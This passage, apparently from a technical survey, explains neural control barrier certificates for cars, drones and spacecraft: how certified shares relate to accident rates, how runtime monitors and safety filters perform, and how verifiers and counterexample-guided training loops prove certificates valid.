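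The kinematic car has three state variables and h uses all of them, so 99.05% is a share of the full boundary. In the dynamic model, which has five state variables, and in TORCS, h receives only the distance from the centre of the track and the heading error. The checking program fills in the missing variables from the most similar recorded state. The figures of 86.4% and 91.14% are therefore shares of a curve in a two-dimensional projection, and they don't cover every state that projects onto it. Two cars with the same position and heading can have very different speeds, and only one of them may be able to stay on the track.

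A certified cell could still contain a violation. The program bounds the network's gradient rigorously, but it estimates the car's dynamics from a few simulated states around each cell and assumes that second derivatives have little effect. It could therefore miss an abrupt change in the dynamics inside a cell, which might happen when a tyre starts to slip.

### Uncertified cells that satisfy the condition

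The opposite error, failing to certify a cell where the condition holds, is also common. Qin and colleagues call the uncertified share a violation rate, but a cell may remain uncertified only because the computed bound is loose. Suppose dh/dt is the sum of two terms, s and −0.8s, and s ranges from 1 to 2 within a cell. The sum is 0.2s, which is always positive in that cell. A program that bounds the terms separately gets minimums of 1 and −1.6, so its lower bound for the sum is −0.6 and it cannot certify the cell. If a smaller cell limits s to between 1 and 1.1, the lower bound becomes 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, and the program can certify that cell.

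Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, measured this effect on a simple vehicle that sets its acceleration directly. For the same network, their program certified 35.1% of the cells it sampled when the cells had sides of 0.1, and 99.6% when they had sides of 0.00125. The condition failed at 0.044% of the individual points they tested, so it held in nearly all of the 64.9% that the coarse check left uncertified. For the cars, Qin and colleagues give only the certified share, so the true violation rates could be much lower than 0.95%, 13.6% and 8.86%.

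### States, boundaries and trajectories

An engineer usually wants to know how many runs end in an accident. The share of the boundary that passes a check and the share of states that satisfy the condition don't measure this. In experiments, such shares have been both much higher and much lower than the share of runs without an accident.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, tested a policy and certificate trained with the SABLAS method for a simulated delivery drone that has an eight-dimensional state and flies among 1,024 others. They then retrained both networks on states where a monitor had detected a collision or a broken certificate condition. The table gives averages over 50 test runs.

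| Share of time | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Drone outside the unsafe set | 93.99% | 99.13% |
| Drone inside the certified set | 87.03% | 100.00% |
| Invariance condition satisfied | 45.38% | 90.66% |

Before retraining, the drone's certificate condition failed more than half the time, but the drone was in an unsafe state only 6% of the time. A simulated ship with a six-dimensional state was almost never unsafe, but its certificate failed much more often.

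These percentages are shares of time, or equivalently of the states the policy visits, not shares of runs. If each test run lasted two minutes, like the runs used for monitoring, 0.87% of the time is about 52 seconds in an unsafe state across all 50 runs. All of that time could come from a single run, or every run could include a collision lasting about one second.

The share of unsafe trajectories can vary widely between systems whose certificates have been proven invalid. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* includes two stochastic systems whose certificates a solver had shown to be invalid. The researchers simulated each system a million times for up to 400 steps. In one, 42.88% of the trajectories became unsafe. None did in the other, whose certificate had been valid until noise was added.

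The share of states that satisfy the condition also depends on which states the tester samples. Bhave and Khound trained certificates for a simulated quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state and sampled thousands of states in a thin band around the boundary. One network's inputs left out the direction of the quadrotor's rotation. It satisfied the condition at 99.97% of the sampled states overall, but at only 69.61% of those where the quadrotor was hovering without rotation. Quadrotors hover often, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how the certificate performs in use. A second network with more complete inputs reached 99.98% overall and 99.06% at the hovering states.

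They then used the second network as a safety filter in 576 simulated flights that started from rest. With the filter alone, five flights (0.9%) ended in a collision, although only about 0.02% of the sampled states near the boundary had violated the condition. These percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of flights and the other a share of states, and the invalid states may not have caused the collisions. In later flights with an extra safety check, the condition held at every state the quadrotor visited near the boundary, yet h still sometimes fell below zero because the controller held each action for 0.05 seconds, while the condition assumes continuous corrections.

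Failure rates can also change when the policy changes. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied filters that combine handwritten safety limits with a learned model of the dynamics. They set a margin that covered the model's error on 95% of steps under the policy that collected the data. Under the policies that reinforcement learning then produced, the same margin covered the error on as few as 3% of steps.

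This happened because the data-collecting policy almost always chose the same action in a given state, so the model could not separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. In one case, it learned the wrong sign for the effect of one of the quadrotor's four motors on its vertical speed. Adding more random variation to the actions during data collection restored coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%. An error larger than the margin matters only when the system is close to a limit, so poor coverage does not always cause accidents. But a test on the old policy's data would not have revealed the problem.

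### Fewer accidents without a proof

The case for using unproved certificates is that a function that is right in most places still contains useful information about danger. A filter can use it to correct actions, a training program to find weak spots, and a monitor to decide when to stop the machine or call a human.

There is good evidence that such filters prevent accidents. Bhave and Khound compared their learned certificate with an extra check that simulates the proposed action before the quadrotor carries it out. The short version simulates one step ahead, and the long version adds 26 steps of braking. All the flights in the table started from rest.

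| Safety method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Learned certificate alone | 5 of 576 flights |
| Short check alone | 23 of 288 |
| Long check alone | 10 of 288 |
| Learned certificate with the short check | 0 of 576 |
| Learned certificate with the long check | 0 of 576 |
| Handwritten certificate with the long check | 0 of 288 |

The certificate and the check worked better together than either did alone. Zero collisions in 576 flights is compatible with a true collision rate of about 0.5%. The check also requires a model of the dynamics, which many reinforcement learning systems lack.

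As the last row shows, these flights could avoid collisions without a learned certificate. The learned certificate did better than the handwritten one when the quadrotor started close to an obstacle and moved towards it at speed. It accepted 48 of these starts as safe, while the handwritten one accepted 27, and none of the accepted starts led to a collision when the long check was on. More permissive settings of the handwritten certificate accepted 151 and 234 starts, but 46 and 83 of these, respectively, ended in collisions with the short check. The learned certificate was still cautious, since braking alone could have avoided a collision from 103 of the starts. For the simpler vehicle that sets its acceleration directly, a well-tuned handwritten certificate was the better choice.

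Derajić found a much larger advantage for learned filters. With two learned filters, a simulated quadrotor succeeded in 90.5% and 88.5% of runs in an environment unlike those used in training, so about one run in ten still failed. With a handwritten filter, it succeeded in 45.0% of runs.

Adding a filter can also help policies trained without one. Kushwaha and Biron tested whether each of 120 policies from other training methods had an acceptably low probability of an unsafe episode. On their own, 78 passed, and 114 passed with the filter added. But on simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained with the filter still broke the speed limit on up to 2.4% of steps.

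### Finding the weak spots

The drone experiments are the clearest evidence that a flawed certificate can help choose which states to retrain on. Yu and colleagues first tested a simpler method that retrains only on states where the drone has already collided. It cut the time in unsafe states from 6.01% to 3.39%, using 878 states. Their own method, which retrains on states that broke either the safety rule or a certificate condition, cut it to 0.87%, using 548 states. The certificate probably helped because its conditions can fail before a collision, so the training data included some of the mistakes that lead to one.

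Yu and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee that the retrained policy is correct and could in principle make a policy worse, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time. The drone became safer after retraining, but its certificate still failed the invariance condition about 9% of the time, so it was far from proving the drone safe.

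Qin and colleagues used their barrier in a similar way. During further policy training, they sometimes started the car at states on the boundary, where it had the most to learn, and its performance improved faster than with ordinary training. This use does not require a valid certificate, because a boundary in slightly the wrong place still gives the car difficult situations to practise.

### Calling a human in time

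Qin and colleagues also proposed a monitor that hands control to a human driver before the car reaches an uncertified part of the boundary. They choose a contour of h inside the certified set and calculate where on it the car could reach an uncertified part within 50 time steps, assuming the sharpest possible bends. The monitor alerts the driver only in those places, so it would rarely interrupt if most of the boundary were certified. They plotted these warning zones for one car but did not report how many accidents the alerts would prevent or how often they would be unnecessary. The monitor also depends on the certified cells being correct, and it would not warn the driver of a violation inside one of them.

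*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* reports measured rates for a different monitor, which tracks the certificate's value during a run and raises an alarm once the value has moved towards danger more persistently than a valid certificate would allow. In one system, stopping at the alarm reduced the share of unsafe trajectories from 42.88% to 22.69%. In another, the monitor raised an alarm in 47.27% of runs, although no trajectories became unsafe. Those alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was invalid, but stopping the system would not have prevented any accidents.

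Another test of the monitor used a simulated robot arm controlled by a large pre-trained policy, with faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. With the monitor, which locked the arm's joints when it raised an alarm, the arm left the workspace in 19. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault. But in some of the 19 failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. A human operator would have had even less time to react, because they could start to respond only after the alarm.

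## How can the conditions be proved at every state?

Samples alone cannot prove that a certificate's conditions hold at every state. A *verifier* is a program that attempts a proof by checking whole regions of states at once. It takes a trained certificate, the dynamics and a region, and reports that the condition holds at every state in the region, that it fails at a particular state, or that the program cannot decide.

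A verifier is *sound* if every condition it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it eventually proves or disproves every condition it is given. Safety depends only on soundness, because a sound verifier never approves an invalid certificate. If the verifier is incomplete, it may fail to approve a valid one, which wastes the engineer's work.

### A grid whose points cover the gaps

The most direct method checks the condition on a grid of states and uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the result to the states in between. The condition has the form q(x) ≥ 0, where q is an expression such as dh/dt + αh and L is its Lipschitz constant. The value of q at a state is the *margin* there. If every grid point has a margin of at least m, and every state is within m/L of a grid point, the condition holds everywhere.

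With a Lipschitz constant of 172 and a margin of 1, each point covers 1/172 on either side, so an interval of length 2 needs 172 points. Ordinary functions can have a constant this large. Suppose the gradient of h has length at most 4 and Lipschitz constant 16, while the state changes at a speed of at most 8 and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant 10. With α = 1, the constant for dh/dt + αh is at most 4 × 10 + 8 × 16 + 1 × 4 = 172.

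The table shows how many points the same spacing requires in a box 2 units wide along every axis, and how long a computer would take to check them at a billion points per second.

| State dimensions | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | Under a microsecond |
| 2 | 29,584 | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 4 | 875 million | 0.9 seconds |
| 6 | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 7 hours |
| 12 | 6.7 × 10²⁶ | 21 billion years |

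These counts are low estimates. If L is defined using straight-line distance, the corners of a six-dimensional grid cell are √6 times as far from its centre as its faces are, so covering them takes 216 times as many points, or about 65 days of computing. A smaller margin also requires more points, because halving the margin halves the spacing.

The cart's certificate is valid, but no finite grid can prove it. Under full braking h stays constant, so with α = 1 the expression dh/dt + αh equals h, which shrinks to zero at the boundary of the certified set. A grid point near the boundary therefore proves the condition only for a very small region around itself.

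A verifier can save work by using small cells only where the margin is small, and by bounding q more tightly within each cell. A bound based on a Lipschitz constant has an error proportional to the cell's width. If the verifier also computes the slope of q at the cell's centre and bounds how fast the slope can change, the error is proportional to the square of the width. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier that uses bounds on second and third derivatives and processes many cells in parallel on a graphics processor. In tests on six systems, it was much faster than earlier methods that used cruder bounds or ran on ordinary processors.

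### Searching for a state that breaks the condition

*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solvers decide whether a logical formula has a solution, including formulas about real numbers. To prove the invariance condition, a verifier asks the solver for a state that breaks it:

h(x) ≥ 0 and dh/dt + αh(x) < 0.

If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no such state exists, so the condition holds on the whole certified set.

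For formulas made of polynomials, the solver Z3 can either find a solution or prove that none exists. It divides the space into finitely many cells in which no polynomial changes sign, so testing one state per cell is enough. The dynamics of many machines involve sines or exponentials, which Z3's method does not cover. The solver dReal handles them, but only up to a tolerance δ that the user chooses. It splits the region into boxes and discards each box that it can show to contain no solution. If it discards them all, it returns "unsatisfiable", which is again a proof that no solution exists.

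Otherwise dReal returns "δ-satisfiable", meaning that a solution exists when every inequality is loosened by δ. As Ren and colleagues point out, this answer does not refute the certificate. For the braking cart with α = 1, the solver searches for a state with h ≥ 0 and h < 0, which is impossible. With a tolerance of 0.001, the formula becomes h ≥ −0.001 and h < 0.001, which has many solutions. dReal may therefore return "δ-satisfiable" even though the certificate is valid. To refute a certificate, the engineer has to confirm that a particular state breaks the original condition.

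These solvers slow down abruptly as networks grow. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues timed them on a system with two state variables in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023). dReal took 1.27 seconds to check a certificate with one hidden layer of 32 units, but did not finish checking one with 64 units in three hours. Z3 did not finish checking even a certificate with a single layer of 20 units in that time.

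The proof is difficult partly because each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 64 units have 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations. Nearly all of them are impossible, because the 64 lines at which the units switch can divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions, but a general-purpose solver starts without this information. Reluplex extends a standard algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLU units directly. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, lists it among the first sound and complete verifiers for deep networks.

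*Mixed-integer programming* also treats the on/off choice explicitly. Suppose a ReLU unit has input y, which lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output z. The verifier adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ ua and z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, these inequalities force z = y, and if a = 0, they force z = 0. The inequalities are all linear, so if the dynamics are linear too, a standard solver can find the exact minimum of h at the next state over all certified states. A minimum of zero or more proves the discrete-time invariance condition. If the minimum is negative, the state where it occurs is a counterexample.

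The solver first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a lower bound on the minimum. If that bound is too low to prove the condition, the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately, so every undecided unit can double the number of cases. The continuous-time condition is harder to encode because it multiplies the gradient of h by the dynamics, and a product of two varying quantities is not linear. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say the method is limited to fairly shallow networks made of linear pieces. They add that SMT and mixed-integer solvers make little use of graphics processors, which can check thousands of regions at once.

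### Replacing curves with straight lines

*Linear bound propagation* doesn't look for the exact minimum. It computes a lower bound quickly, and if the bound is positive, the condition holds.

Suppose the task is to prove that q(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 0.5x is positive for every x from −2 to 2. Its true minimum is 0.5, at x = −1. The simplest method bounds the two terms separately. The ReLU term is at least 0 and −0.5x is at least −1, so q is at least −1, which is too weak to prove that q is positive.

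Keeping x in the calculation gives a better bound. When the input y of a ReLU unit can be positive or negative, any line sy with slope s between 0 and 1 lies on or below the unit's output. Therefore q(x) ≥ s(x + 1) − 0.5x, and the verifier can use any s in that range.

| Slope s | Lower bound on q | Lowest value for x from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5x | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5x + 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

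With s = 0.5 the terms in x cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum. In a larger network, the verifier works backwards from the output and replaces each unit with a line below or above it, depending on the sign of the weight that follows. It ends with a linear function of the state, whose minimum over a box is at a corner. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

The continuous-time condition also involves the gradient of h, the dynamics, and the choice of action. Vertovec and colleagues extended the method to cover all three:

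- The gradient of a network is a product of one matrix per layer. The verifier bounds each matrix with linear functions, and then bounds their products.
- Within a small region, the verifier replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation and adds a proven limit on its error.
- The condition is linear in the action, so the best allowed action is always at the limits of the actuators. The verifier needs to consider only those limits.

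To bound a product of two quantities a and b, it uses their lowest values in the region. Since (a − a_min)(b − b_min) is never negative,

ab ≥ b_min·a + a_min·b − a_min·b_min.

This bound can be too low by up to 1 if both quantities range from 1 to 2, but by at most 0.01 if they range from 1 to 1.1. A verifier that cannot decide a region can therefore split it into smaller regions and try again, a procedure called *branch and bound*.

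Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. In each simplex, the verifier first tries to prove that every state either lies outside the certified set or satisfies the invariance condition. It then uses the opposite bounds to look for a counterexample, which is a state that is certainly in the certified set and where even the upper bound on dh/dt + αh is negative. If neither attempt succeeds, the verifier splits the simplex along its longest edge, which happens most often where h or dh/dt + αh is close to zero.

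They tested six certificates made of smooth tanh units, each for a different system, and gave dReal the same networks where it applied.

| Units per hidden layer | Time with linear bounds | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
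| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | Not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | Not applicable |

The new method proved all six certificates valid. It was more than 300 times faster than dReal on the two systems that dReal finished, although it ran on a modest graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The hardest certificate to verify needed three million regions, even though its network had only 128 units and was not the largest. It was probably the certificate for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, while the other systems have two or three.

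### A general-purpose verifier

Vertovec and colleagues wrote their program for control barrier functions, but the verifier α,β-CROWN applies the same approach to any expression built from supported operations, such as additions, products, sines and common network units. An engineer can therefore combine the policy, the dynamics and the certificate in one expression and verify its sign. According to *Vancomycert*, the β-CROWN component of this verifier has consistently placed first in VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verifiers.

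Li and colleagues describe how the program usually works. It first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards violations from many starting states. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole region in a single pass. If those bounds are too loose, it splits the region into smaller ones and processes tens of thousands of them at a time on a graphics processor. It keeps searching for counterexamples as it splits, because they can be easier to find in small regions. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

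The verifier accepts only boxes as regions, but a certified set rarely has that shape. An engineer could require the invariance condition throughout a box around the certified set, but valid certificates often fail that test. The cart's certificate does, because beyond the boundary the brakes cannot raise h. Li and colleagues instead have the program prove, for every state in the box, that

h(x) < 0 or the best allowed action gives dh/dt + αh(x) ≥ 0.

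The α in the program's name refers to adjustable slopes like s in the example above. The β refers to another way of splitting, in which the program handles the case where a ReLU unit is on separately from the case where it is off. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that this split alone may not improve the bounds, because the calculation does not automatically use the fact that the unit is on.

In the earlier example, q = 0.5x + 1 when the unit is on. Over the whole interval from −2 to 2, its lowest value is 0, at x = −2. But the unit is off there, since it is on only when x + 1 ≥ 0. To account for this, the program subtracts β(x + 1) for some β ≥ 0. Where the unit is on, this cannot raise the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, it is 0.5x + 1 − 0.5(x + 1) = 0.5, which is the true minimum. The program searches for good values of α and β together.

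### Certificates with kinks

ReLU networks consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the network has no gradient. The continuous-time invariance condition uses the gradient, so it does not apply directly at a kink. Dawson and colleagues therefore advise using smooth units such as tanh for continuous-time certificates. The discrete-time condition compares values of h rather than slopes, so kinks do not cause this problem.

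Kinks take up no volume, but a verifier cannot ignore them. Zhang and colleagues show this with the certificate h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose certified set is a diamond. The dynamics are

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on the action u. On each flat piece of h, some action satisfies the condition. At the top corner of the diamond, (0, 1), two pieces meet. To keep h from falling, the piece on the right requires u ≤ −5 and the piece on the left requires u ≥ 5. No action does both, and the system leaves the diamond.

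On the boundary, the condition fails only at this corner and the opposite one, so random samples of the boundary would almost never include a failure. Yet wherever x₂ is above 1/5 inside the diamond, x₂ keeps rising whatever the action, because x₁ is never more than 1 there. Likewise, x₂ keeps falling wherever it is below −1/5. The system is therefore bound to leave the certified set from all of these states, which make up 64% of the diamond's area.

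Some earlier verifiers treated the slope of a ReLU unit as a step function, 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and then applied the theorem for smooth certificates. Ren and colleagues object that the theorem requires a continuous gradient, and a step function is not continuous.

Zhang and colleagues derived an exact condition instead. At every boundary state, at least one of the pieces that meet there must have an allowed action that keeps the system in that piece without lowering h. Their program divides the state space into cubes, keeps those that may contain part of the boundary, and lists the flat pieces in them. It then solves an optimisation problem for each piece and for each combination of pieces that meet. Ten pieces that meet at one state can form up to 1,023 combinations.

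This condition requires only that some allowed action work, so a certificate can satisfy it and still fail under a particular policy. One certificate for an aircraft avoiding a tree failed a dReal check that assumed a given steering policy. At the counterexample, h fell at a rate of 1.30 under that policy but rose slightly with no steering. The certificate was valid as a control barrier function, and a safety filter could have used it to correct the policy.

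Ren and colleagues found a simpler exact condition for systems whose policy is fixed. On each flat piece, h has a constant gradient w. The certified set is forward invariant if and only if

w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary state in every piece that contains a full-sized part of the boundary, including the edges of the piece. Here f(x) is the rate of change of the state. It is easy to see why the edges matter. If w·f(x) were negative at a kink, it would also be negative at nearby boundary states on the same piece, because f changes continuously, and the system would leave there. The verifier needs only one check per piece and can ignore the combinations.

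To find the pieces, the algorithm takes one state where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it locates the boundary. It then follows the boundary from each piece to its neighbours until it finds no new ones. For linear dynamics, a linear program determines exactly whether the condition holds on each piece. For nonlinear dynamics, an optimiser first looks for a state where w·f(x) is negative. Any such state refutes the certificate, as happened with seven of the 24 networks tested. If the optimiser finds none, dReal attempts the proof.

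### What an inconclusive verdict means

Ren and colleagues also ran the method of Zhang and colleagues on the same 24 networks. It proved five valid and either returned "unknown" or ran out of memory on the other 19. The new method showed that 12 of those 19 were valid and seven were invalid, so the lack of a verdict was poor evidence of whether a network was valid.

The five proofs also assume that the optimiser in Zhang and colleagues' method finds the true minimum of each problem. Optimisers for nonlinear problems often return a worse solution, and if the true minimum is negative but the optimiser misses it, the program can approve an invalid certificate. A verifier that uses a lower bound on the minimum avoids this error, because a loose bound can only make it less likely to approve a certificate.

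Giving the verifier more time helps when its bounds are loose, but may not help when the margin is zero. Any small box that contains part of the boundary of the cart's certified set has some states with h < 0 and others with h > 0. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the whole box lies outside the certified set, or that dh/dt + αh, which equals h when the cart brakes, is nonnegative throughout the box. If the box is split, some of the smaller boxes still contain part of the boundary and have the same problem.

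Lyapunov functions always have a zero margin at the target, where the system stands still, so Li and colleagues leave a small region around the target out of the check. Their proof therefore shows that the system reaches this region and stays there, but not that it settles exactly at the target.

### How large a certificate can be

For each exact method and number of state dimensions, the table gives the largest network with more than one hidden layer for which the method determined whether the conditions hold.

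| Method | State dimensions | Units per hidden layer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 512, 512 | 10 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 64, 64 | 3.3 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 32, 32, 32 | 3.9 hours |
| Ren and colleagues | 2 | 96, 96 | 13 minutes |
| Ren and colleagues | 3 | 96, 96 | 5.5 hours |
| Ren and colleagues | 4 | 24, 24 | 6.3 hours |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 12, 12 | 8.6 hours |

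Ren and colleagues' method took about 40 times as long on a network of 24 units in six dimensions as on one of 192 units in two. Zhang and colleagues also found that the number of state dimensions had the largest effect on running time. One reason is that a network can have many more flat pieces in higher dimensions. The switching boundaries of 64 units in a single layer divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions, but can divide a six-dimensional space into about 83 million. In the three-dimensional case in the table, listing the pieces and their intersections took all but 18 seconds of the 3.3 hours.

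Zhang and colleagues' six-dimensional certificate is for the same satellite problem that Dawson and colleagues used as an example. It has about 2,400 adjustable parameters, compared with about 68,000 in the network Dawson and colleagues trained. The satellite's equations are also linear, which makes each check easier than it would be for most robots.

Linear bounds handle larger networks, but splitting the state space into regions takes much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. On the hardest benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues, the verifier examined about 1,400 regions per second. Three million regions in four dimensions correspond to about 42 divisions along each axis. At the same speed and resolution, six dimensions would take about 43 days, and twelve, the number in a standard quadrotor model, would take about 600 million years. These are rough extrapolations, because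 a verifier does not split evenly and newer hardware is much faster. Even a computer a million times as fast would need about 600 years for twelve dimensions.

There is no fixed limit on the number of dimensions a proof can handle. Zhang and colleagues verified a 16-unit certificate for an eight-dimensional system in 35 seconds, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues obtained proofs in up to nine dimensions by training certificates to be easy to verify. But *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, from July 2026, calls very high-dimensional systems a fundamental challenge, because the computation needed for branch and bound grows rapidly with the state dimension. It suggests reducing the number of dimensions or using the structure of systems made of loosely connected parts.

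A large policy need not prevent a proof, because the condition for a control barrier function does not involve the policy. A verifier can therefore prove that a small certificate is valid even when the machine's policy network is far too large to analyse, provided that a safety filter enforces the certificate whenever the machine runs.

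## Can training and proof be combined?

When a verifier rejects a certificate, it often returns a state where a condition fails. An engineer can add that counterexample to the training data, train the network again and repeat the check. Computer scientists first developed this cycle, called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), to write programs automatically.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) uses the term *neural proof* for a set of conditions together with a trained network that meets them. The learner trains the network on only a finite set of samples, while the verifier uses the system's full equations. Abate, who helped write one of the main tools for this method, admits the pairing is unintuitive but finds it works on many kinds of problems.

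### One round of the loop

Suppose the cart from the first section always brakes fully when it is moving towards the limit, and a learner has to find a single number k in the certificate

h(p, v) = 10 − p − v²/k for v > 0.

The cart may start at position 2 with speed 4, so h has to be zero or more there, which requires k ≥ 2. The real stopping distance is v²/4, so any k from 2 to 4 gives a valid certificate. A larger k certifies states from which the cart cannot stop in time. With α = 1, one round goes as follows:

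1. The learner finds a value that meets the conditions at every sampled state, say k = 5.
2. The verifier searches for a certified state that breaks the invariance condition and finds position 6.8 with speed 4. There h = 3.2 − 16/5 = 0 and dh/dt = −4 + 16/5 = −0.8, so h is about to become negative.
3. The program adds this state to the data. At this state dh/dt + h is −0.8 whatever k is, so the learner can only remove the state from the certified set, which requires k < 5.
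4. The learner trains again with the new state included.

If the learner now picks k = 3, the verifier finds no counterexample and the loop stops. This last check is the proof, so it doesn't matter how many samples the learner used or how it chose them. The proof covers every state in the region checked, for the final certificate and policy and the equations given to the verifier.

However, the loop may never stop. The counterexample rules out k = 5 but not k = 4.5. A learner that picks 4.5, then 4.25, then 4.125, and so on gets a new counterexample every time and never reaches 4. A large network has many more ways to fail, because fixing the condition at one state can break it at another. There may also be no valid certificate, either because the system is unsafe or because the network is too small to represent one. If the loop runs out of time, the engineer has no proof and usually does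 not know which of these problems is responsible.

### The FOSSIL tool

The program FOSSIL runs this loop automatically. The user supplies the equations, the starting and unsafe sets and the size of the network, and the program can train a controller along with the certificate. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *Fossil 2.0*, tested the second version on 17 benchmarks with two to eight state variables. Because the loop might never end, they counted a run as a failure if it had found no proof after 25 rounds, or 100 for two of the more complex properties. They ran each benchmark ten times, and between 70% and 100% of its runs ended in a proof. Four of the benchmarks were about safety alone.

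| State variables | Controls | Units per hidden layer | Runs with a proof | Mean time | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 70% | 124 s | 32 s |
| 3 | 1 | 15 | 90% | 12 s | 2.4 s |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 | 2 | 10, 10 | 100% | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |

The eight-dimensional result is less impressive than it looks, because all ten units in that network are linear and the certificate is therefore only a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. The solver still took up about three quarters of the running time.

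A failed run is weak evidence that no certificate exists. On one two-dimensional benchmark, the first version of FOSSIL found a proof in one of ten runs, and the second version succeeded in all ten with a network of the same size. Edwards and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better loss function, better communication between learner and verifier, and more efficient code.

### Fixing part of the certificate in advance

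*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The spacecraft moves in a plane, so its state has two position and two velocity coordinates. Its speed limit falls from about 0.22 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres to 0.2 at the target.

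Their certificate has to prove that the spacecraft both stays safe and docks. In the sign convention used here, h must rise by at least a fixed amount ε at every step from a certified state outside the docking region. Since h has an upper limit, it cannot rise forever, so the spacecraft must eventually dock. The proof gives a loose bound on docking time because ε is only 0.0000001. If h could rise by 10, the proof would allow 100 million steps, whereas trained controllers typically docked in 50 to 60 steps in simulation.

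The loop rarely succeeded when the network had to learn the whole certificate, so Mandal and colleagues added a *filter*, here a short test that runs before the network. The test sets h to a fixed negative value if the state is unsafe and to a fixed high value if the spacecraft has docked. The network supplies h only for the remaining states. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction, as it was meant to in CRABS, so neither the learner nor the verifier has to handle it. The high value at the dock also makes it easier for h to rise on the last step.

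The experiments used five starting regions, squares between 2 and 10 metres wide, with five runs for each and a limit of 12 hours per run. Without the filter, one run out of 25 produced a proof. With it, all five runs succeeded for the 4-metre square and two of five for the 6-metre square, but none succeeded for the larger squares.

To cover larger regions, they chained several controllers together. The first takes the spacecraft from a small square to the dock. The second starts from a larger square and only has to reach the first controller's certified set, from which the first proof guarantees docking. A simple rule then switches to the first controller. Each controller has its own certificate and proof, so no single network has to cover the whole region. The table shows one such chain.

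| Width of starting square | Controllers | Runs with a proof | Fastest total time | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 10 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 14 m | 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 18 m | 4 | 5 of 5 | 3.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 22 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.7 hours | 7.7 hours |

The largest square has 13 times the area of the largest one that a single controller could handle. The reported times are somewhat optimistic, because each row builds on the fastest run of every earlier stage. An engineer also has to choose the intermediate squares, and Mandal and colleagues leave finding a general rule for this to future work.

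### A search that has to end

Filters and chains make the loop more likely to stop, but they do not guarantee it. Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, obtain a guarantee for part of the search. They first train the whole network in the usual way. If the verifier rejects it, they freeze every layer except the last and search only for new last-layer weights. The certificate then has the form

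h(x) = c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + … + c_Mφ_M(x) + b,

where the functions φ are the outputs of the frozen layers and the learner can change only b and the numbers c.

This makes the search much easier. Suppose the invariance condition is h(x′) ≥ γh(x) at every state x in the region, where x′ is the next state and γ is a fixed number. At any given x, the values of φ at x and x′ are known, so the condition is a linear inequality in the weights. Each counterexample therefore rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The valid weights form a convex set, so any average of two valid choices is also valid.

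The learner proposes weights near the centre of the region that the counterexamples have not yet ruled out, so if a proposal fails, the new inequality removes a large part of that region. This would also help with the cart. If k has to lie between 2 and 8, the first proposal is 5. The counterexample leaves the range from 2 to 5, and the next proposal, 3.5, is valid.

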